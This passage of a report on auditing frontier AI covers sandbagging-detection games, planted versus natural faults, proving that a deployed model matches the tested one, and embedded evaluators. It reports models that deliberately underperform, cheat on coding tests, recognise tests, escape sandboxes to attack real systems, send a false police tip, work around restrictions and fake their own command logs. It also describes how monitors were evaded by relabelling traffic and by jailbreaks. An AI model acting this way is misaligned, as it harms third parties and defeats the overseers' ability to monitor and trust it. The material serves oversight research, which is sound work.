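Two right out of five is below the average for guessing, but it doesn't show that these auditors do worse than chance, because someone who tossed a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. Taylor and colleagues state that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. The result does show that a determined opponent can defeat skilled government testers who have 240 person-hours and access to the model's weights, which is more than many outside testers get.

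Anthropic's auditor had an easier task, because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide, and some of them wrote openly about their aim in their private reasoning. The automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, judged all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time. Treutlein and colleagues accept that sabotage disguised as honest mistakes would be much harder to catch.

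Their more useful finding is that the automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost when the agent averaged over thousands of them. Bowman found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. A regulator who received only the summary would have missed these two saboteurs, even though neither did much to conceal its sabotage.

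### Whether deeper access finds more

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and the underperformance study partly supports this. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly misled the auditors. They also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged the underperforming model that the team later recommended for deployment. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives, so the team didn't trust them and had no good way of knowing that this result was right.

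*Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, concludes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get, including permission to train the model. Training was the most effective method in the game.

AuditBench seems to suggest the opposite, since its three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four points on models with the stronger training against disclosure. This was partly because the agent used the tools badly. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, and the sparse autoencoder showed features about programming competitions. The agent then asked the model generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

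The black-box tools also let auditors feed the model raw text to continue and choose the first words of its answer, which ordinary customers can't do in a public chat window. An auditor with only the public product would be limited to something close to plain chat, at 35.5 per cent. So allowing these kinds of input is one easy way for a company to improve an outside audit without exposing the model's weights.

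How much internal access helps also depends on the fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted one of three medical biases in each of 163 models. Some models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but one made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Without such tools, the auditor's success depended largely on how often a model mentioned the patient's race, age or sex in its written reasoning.

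### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

All these detection rates come from deliberately planted faults. The rates are too optimistic if natural faults are harder to find, and there is good evidence that many planted faults are unusually easy to find. Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model intensively on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this leaves marks in the model's internal activity even when it processes unrelated text. An AI agent could use those marks to work out the subject of the training across 33 altered models. The paper calls the signals "artificially strong" compared with those that ordinary, varied training would leave.

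Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They planted three harmless quirks in models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers worked it into the model's normal training data, which is closer to how a natural fault would arise.

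The replication of the Marks game showed the same problem on a smaller scale. The two prompting methods that had occasionally exposed the original model's secret almost never worked on the copy, although both models had the same kind of objective. The earlier result came from small models and this one from a single model, but they suggest that a tool that works on one planted fault may not work on another.

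Some planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that started to underperform without such training would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and auditors might catch it by reading that reasoning. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which the planted models could not do.

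Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that hinder the auditor. When Wang and colleagues re-examined two earlier collections of altered models, they found that one common white-box tool worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities. In their own medical models, the pattern varied from one bias to another. Subtracting a few points from the published detection rates is therefore not a reliable way to allow for the artificial faults.

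The researchers who build these models mostly concede the objection and try to make the faults more varied or more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that a tool should have to work on many kinds of planted fault, since nobody knows which kind best resembles the faults in future models. Wang and colleagues recommend partly blending the altered model back into the original, which preserved more of the original's normal behaviour and, up to a point, kept the planted bias intact. Both suggestions are sensible, but the faults are still artificial. For now, an auditor's failures are more informative than its successes, because an auditor that misses an unusually easy fault will probably miss harder ones, while a success may be due to how the fault was planted.

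There is little evidence from real models. Anthropic reports that its agents found natural behaviours in Claude Opus 4 before release, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which some conversations drifted, so the methods do find some faults that nobody planted. But there is no complete list of Claude's natural faults, so the detection rate is unknown. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether the benefit of auditing tools on planted faults carries over to natural ones.

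Old models could provide a better test, because some have natural faults that were discovered only after release. Researchers could give those models to auditors who have never heard of the faults. Human auditors who follow the field but don't know about the faults would be hard to find, and an AI auditor would need training data that ends before the first public reports. The test would also include only faults that somebody eventually noticed. Still, it would measure how often auditors detect faults that nobody planted.

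## Proving that the model tested is the model in use

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The score put Llama 4 Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it came from a different version from the one people could download. In its announcement, which Willison's *llama 4* reproduces, Meta credited the score to "an experimental chat version".

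LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, which suggests Meta had tuned it to win votes. The released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o.

Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that the model's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and it tightened the policy. Meta had technically disclosed the difference, but a reader who saw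 the ranking and downloaded Maverick would still have got a different model from the one ranked.

### What can change after a test

An audit covers one version of a model, with one set of instructions and safeguards. Even if outside testers get the final model before release, the company can later retrain it, loosen a filter, compress the weights to save money or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that users don't see). *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version is running as feasible with current methods. With that proof, an auditor could tell whether earlier test results still apply.

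Resellers can also swap the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, and 187 academic papers that had used them. They tested 24 models from three of these services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which uses a model's answers to estimate which model it is. On medical exam questions, the services' supposed Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37 per cent right, compared with 84 per cent for Google's own. Some resold models also scored nearly twice as high for harmful answers as the official versions, and others scored lower. A fingerprint match shows only that the model is probably the one advertised, and a reseller can still switch models after the check.

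### Comparing the answers

An outsider can look for a substitution without the company's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of answers, one from the reference model and one from the model in use. The auditor sends both models the same prompts several times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The auditor then pairs up answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token, a word or part of a word. If the models are identical, answers from different piles should match about as often as answers from the same pile. The distance between the piles is therefore:

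average matches within pile 1 + average matches within pile 2 − 2 × average matches between the piles

Suppose two answers from the same pile match in 12 positions on average, but two from different piles match in only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the answers into two new piles 1,000 times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the models probably differ.

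When Gao and colleagues ran the test on models they had compressed or watermarked, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median detection rate was 77.4 per cent. They then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. The method also works for closed models, since an auditor can save answers on the day of the audit and compare them with new ones later.

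A dishonest provider can pass this test by substituting another model for only some of the answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when a compressed model wrote 20 per cent of the answers, the test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. A provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can also send those to the right model and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

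A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, such as how much randomness the provider allows. An audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16. For each of 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When another model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected the substitute in one of the other three, where the developer itself was running the previous release of the same model. This is worrying because safety auditors often need to tell two releases of one model apart.

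*API-TAIL* also needs the claimed model's weights, and so far it has covered only models with about 30 billion parameters. It is designed to treat a changed system prompt as legitimate variation. This suits a customer who wants the model they paid for, but an auditor who tested the model under particular instructions needs to know when those instructions change.

Someone who has the weights could instead rerun a request and compare the two answers word for word. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts, and the services' answers never exactly matched their own, even with the randomness switched off. Different chips and software round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change a word and everything after it. MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding. That makes exact reruns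 possible, though the tester still needs the weights.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into or tamper with. Its chip can sign a record of what ran inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that uses enclaves both for the audit and for serving the model afterwards:

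1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. An enclave starts up from published software, and the chip signs a statement of what it loaded. The company and the auditor check this statement before they send anything.
3. The company sends its model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so the auditor never sees the weights and the company never sees the questions.
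4. The enclave runs the test and calculates a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight. It signs a record that links the model's hash, the test and the result, and publishes it in a public log.
5. When the company later loads a model to serve customers, a new enclave compares its hash with the one in the log and refuses to continue if they differ. Customers receive a signed record with each answer.

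The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU), and it was about 100 times slower than the GPU. Most of that gap comes from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size in an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a GPU built for AI. The enclave reduced total output by less than 3 per cent with 64 requests at once and by 15 per cent with a single request. Enclaves are therefore already cheap enough for everyday use with small models. The largest models need several GPUs, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that an enclave could not yet span more than one.

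Everyone still has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would make a result harder to fake, but a single compromised enclave could then leak the weights. The signed record also covers only what the enclave loaded. If a safety filter runs on another machine, the company can switch it off without changing the hash.

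Schnabl and colleagues also allow a company to audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model, with a signed record that the copy was made from that model. This seems too generous, because the record doesn't prove that the two models behave alike. In the team's own tests, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9 per cent, though part of the difference came from other settings.

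### Proofs that hide the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can use mathematics, rather than trust in a chip, to prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret inputs. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights. Nobody can read the weights from the commitment, and the company can't later claim to have committed to different ones.

The proof system then turns the calculation into polynomials, expressions such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1 but vastly longer. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can have the same value at no more than *d* points. So once the company has committed itself, the system checks the values at a randomly chosen point. If the degree is a billion and there are 10³⁷ points to choose from, the chance that a false calculation passes is at most 1 in 10²⁸. Random masking keeps the values used in the check from revealing the weights.

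*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole audits with a system called ZkAudit. The company commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then sends a question written as a program, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it ran the program on the committed data and weights.

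The models were small image classifiers and a film recommender. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a film cost as little as $0.42. Checking for copyrighted images or for the balance of demographic groups cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 because it had to prove the training twice to see how a change in the inputs would have altered the recommendations. The proofs reveal the model's architecture and don't protect against earlier tampering with the training data.

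Language models are far larger. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called such proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters. That was out of date by November, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model from the leaderboard dispute. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described a system for models of about 30 billion parameters. The table compares both systems with zkLLM, an earlier system whose speed *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured.

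| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

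*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model alone, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as producing the same text. This makes it impractical to prove every chatbot reply, but an audit needs only some of them. Sable costs 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, so proving 3,000 test answers of that length would cost about $192.

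An auditor could also pick customers' replies at random and demand proofs for them afterwards. If a different model wrote 5 per cent of the replies, demanding exact proofs for 60 of them would expose at least one substitution about 95 per cent of the time, since 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.05. Occasional substitution like this is hard to detect with statistical tests.

FlashProve can't do all of this yet. Solberg, who works on a rival system, writes that FlashProve's proof by default confirms only one token, the model's most likely next word after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. A test of an AI agent can run for hours and use far more than 1,024 tokens. Sable checks whole replies and handles up to 16,384 tokens, but it doesn't hide the weights, so a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

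Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, which changes its behaviour a little. With FlashProve, the model's most likely next word differs from the original's at 7 to 9 per cent of positions, and with Sable it differs at about 14 per cent for Qwen2.5. The proof applies to the whole-number version, so if a company proved its test results on that version and served customers the ordinary one, the audit would again cover a different model from the one in use.

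*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system meant to avoid this by proving replies from models as companies normally run them. It is also designed to cover the hidden system prompt, which matters because a new prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights.

Most of what must still be trusted is the software. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Anthropic has demonstrated the system on Meta's model, not on its own model, Claude.

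*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the parties will trust only cryptography, and sealed hardware when they are willing to trust the chip. This is sensible advice at current prices.

### Which changes need a new audit

Comparing hashes shows whether a model has changed, but not how much. The hash changes completely whether a company has fixed a trivial fault or removed the model's safety training. A rule requiring a full audit for every new hash would therefore be very expensive for a company that updates its model every few weeks, and the company might put off useful repairs.

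Gao and colleagues' test can help here because it measures how far apart two models' answers are. Some of the Llama services they checked were further from Meta's original than a different model would have been. But a small distance on Wikipedia passages doesn't rule out a large change in how the model handles requests about weapons. A workable rule might require the company to rerun the original safety tests automatically whenever the hash changes, and to call the auditor back if any result moves by more than an agreed amount. Changes to filters, tools and system prompts would need to trigger the same tests.

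### A perfect proof of a poor test

These methods can establish that a stated test ran on a stated model, or that the model in use is the one tested, but not that the test measures safety or fairness. A company could produce a valid zero-knowledge proof of a bias audit that used random scores, as some of New York's bias audits did. If a model deliberately performs badly on a test of dangerous abilities, an enclave will still sign the misleadingly low score.

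Proof of the model's identity would have settled only part of the Llama 4 dispute. It could have shown at once that the leaderboard score belonged to a different version, but cryptography can't establish how well people's votes for long answers with emoticons measure a model's quality.

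## Evaluators working inside AI companies

Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs can show that the model tested is the one customers use, but AI companies also run models they have not released to customers. Employees use these models as agents that write code, run experiments and help train and monitor other models, often with fewer restrictions than the public versions. An internal agent that misbehaves may be able to reach the company's model weights, start training runs or alter its safety-testing software.

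### What a test before release misses

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise inside the company, often long before release. Many also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every agent. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the incidents of summer 2026 support its case.

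In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some internal models in a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running risky software. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recounts that the models escaped through a flaw in the server that supplied the sandbox with software packages. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1 per cent of its internal agents' traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these cybersecurity tests. Missing 0.1 per cent of 10 million agent actions would mean missing 10,000, which can include the most dangerous ones.

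Anthropic had similar trouble because someone had misconfigured a test. Claude was told it was working in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models lacked the released versions' cyber safeguards because the tests were meant to measure their full ability. One outside partner had built all the tests involved, so hiring a third party does not guarantee a sound test.

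### The false police tip and OpenAI's pause

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

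In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so the restrictions were too easy to get around, and the monitoring was too slow to make up for it. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another control added after the summer's incidents. A classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpectedly gotten online. If so, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This improves on reading transcripts later, when a reviewer can only discover the tip after it has been sent.

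OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already extended its monitoring, after the Hugging Face break-in, to training and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the newer controls:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break the containment.
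- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.
- Staff write safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

These are good examples of governance-by-design, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and an agent can do a lot in that time. In the police-tip case, the problem was slow detection, so a faster stop button would not have helped. A tester who has access only to the finished model can't check any of this, because finding a hole in the sandbox or timing the halt requires access to the company's own systems.

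### Amodei's proposal

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way to give outsiders that access in an essay urging AI companies to slow down the improvement of their models. A company could easily break such a promise in private, so Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside each frontier company to check. They would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's own risk teams. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei asks the evaluators to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

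The evaluators could publish their findings. The company could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman of OpenAI then also promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

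On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

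METR did not always have this freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked their review entirely, although it redacted nothing.

Elsewhere, companies have so far mostly made commitments rather than put them into practice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes these commitments and notes that some companies have published principles for outside assessments. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

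### What the first evaluators found

METR had tried the idea at Anthropic in March 2026, six months before Amodei's essay. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The system covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid the monitors by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

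The monitors also missed subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of METR finding it. Basic jailbreaks reliably got past the monitors, even when METR had warned them about the attack. These are impressive results for three weeks' work by one person. The subagent fix is also a specific repair that the public can match to a specific outside finding, which the Belfer Center researchers could rarely find.

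METR next investigated the Hugging Face break-in. With Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, it spent six days at OpenAI in July and August instead of the planned two. The investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access data from the infrastructure.

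The transcripts were poor evidence because about 10 per cent of the agents' activity was missing and, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents had faked the record of their own commands. An auditor therefore needs a log that the agent can't write to. Even so, the investigators identified one of the models' main motives, which was to find out how the test scored them.

The largest assessment completed so far examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI improves the next AI much faster than people could, safeguards may not keep up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers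 and AI use.

The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With other developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

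The access mattered most where METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, while the private version expressed less certainty. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone who had read both versions could see how much doubt the public wording left out, though it was not false.

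In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The terms let it redact anything that was not public, which is broader than the list in Amodei's essay. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not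 discuss.

### A plan for permanent evaluators

Jacob Charnock and seven co-authors, several of them from the research organisation GovAI, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* nine days after Amodei's essay. One co-author, Stephen Casper, had argued that black-box access is insufficient. The paper makes a security argument that may appeal to companies. Evaluators who work on company laptops in company offices can see more and take less information away with them, whereas remote access sends credentials over the internet, where someone may steal them. Evaluators who already know the systems can also start investigating an incident at once. Prevention may save money too, since OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

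Companies that host evaluators would take on some legal risk, which they could avoid by refusing. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's forensic report. AI companies may fear that evaluators' notes will end up in court too. The paper partly concedes this point, but replies that an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would provide no assurance.

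The paper poses seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before they start:

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents; limits on agents; model alignment; other areas | At least the first three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work |
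| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or permanently | Permanently |
| When do they investigate? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand; evaluators keep editorial control |
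| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually a government body |

Monitoring, the first priority, works only if the monitors cover an agent's activity, recognise harmful behaviour and get the warning to someone in time. Suppose they cover 95 per cent of harmful actions and flag 80 per cent of those, and reviewers deal with 90 per cent of the flags in time. The company then stops about 68 per cent of harmful actions (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90), which is lower than the rate at any single step. METR's pilot examined coverage and accuracy but not, as far as its published account shows, whether anyone reviewed the warnings in time. Charnock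 and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole sequence.

The second priority is testing the limits on what agents can do, in case monitoring fails. Evaluators could instruct a capable model to try to escape from a real sandbox, then measure how long the company takes to notice. They could also check whether agents can get passwords, data or computing power that their tasks don't require. Nobody seems to have tried this kind of assessment before an incident.

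The third is alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match what its developers intended. Evaluators need to examine versions saved during training, because a model may openly reason about deceiving people midway through, then learn to keep such thoughts out of its written reasoning before release. In one run of OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. A company's own tests can also miss serious problems. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a model that was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

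The case for permanent evaluators is that evaluation results go out of date. Companies constantly give internal agents new tools and permissions, and an update could undo an earlier fix. A permanent team would notice such problems sooner and could check that the fixes work. Quarterly reports would suit these frequent changes better than yearly ones, but preparing them would take time from evaluators, who are already in short supply.

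### Capture, redaction and access to people

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, criticised Amodei's plan within days, in interviews with Krywko.

Chiodo said that auditors need access to people above all, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. METR's interviews at Anthropic partly meet this objection, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes adding access to staff meetings and internal messaging channels. Employees can explain which documents matter and describe habits that nobody wrote down, but they may also watch what they say or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

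Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Six people can't cover all those roles at a company the size of Anthropic. It is probably best to divide the work among several organisations, as Anthropic has begun to do, and to state plainly which areas nobody has examined.

The objection about capture is harder to answer. Chiodo said that auditors with a badge and a desk go to Friday drinks and almost become friends with the people they have to criticise. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before it moved in. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

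METR's record suggests that it is still willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, after 11 weeks inside the company, METR disagreed with Anthropic again about the early-warning threshold. These disagreements are encouraging, but they don't rule out capture, because readers can't see which criticisms a friendly evaluator has left out.

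Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and audit firms have faced the same problem, and they rotate their inspectors or make them wait before taking a job with a company they have examined. Rotation has a drawback here, since METR found the relabelling flaw only because its tester had learned how Anthropic's systems worked. A less disruptive safeguard is to have colleagues who never work at the company review the findings. Outside funding also helps, and METR already refuses payment from Anthropic, though the company still chooses its evaluators. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed rules that would bar financial ties between evaluators and developers and use a rating and assignment system to stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Assignment was also part of the system that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest.

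Chiodo said that a company whose first proposal reserves the right to withhold information has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected redactions to be a political and commercial matter, not a technical one. Their concern was reasonable, since two months later Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report on commercial grounds. METR still published an unwelcome conclusion, but readers outside the company can't check whether the evidence supports it. Some secrecy is hard to avoid when the evidence explains how to build a more powerful model faster.

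A government body could check, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that in particularly serious cases, evaluators could send one a largely unredacted report. This would also partly answer Gyges's other main objection, that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. An AI company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The paper acknowledges that reporting to government may be hard to arrange while the assessments remain voluntary, because companies may refuse to take part if evaluators can do this.

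## Rules that call for outside audits in the United States and the European Union

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York already had safety and reporting laws for large developers, but neither state requires an audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under those laws, developers generally assess and disclose their own handling of risk (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

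### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". Such a company trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, and had revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion calculations a second, would pass the computing threshold after about 29 days.

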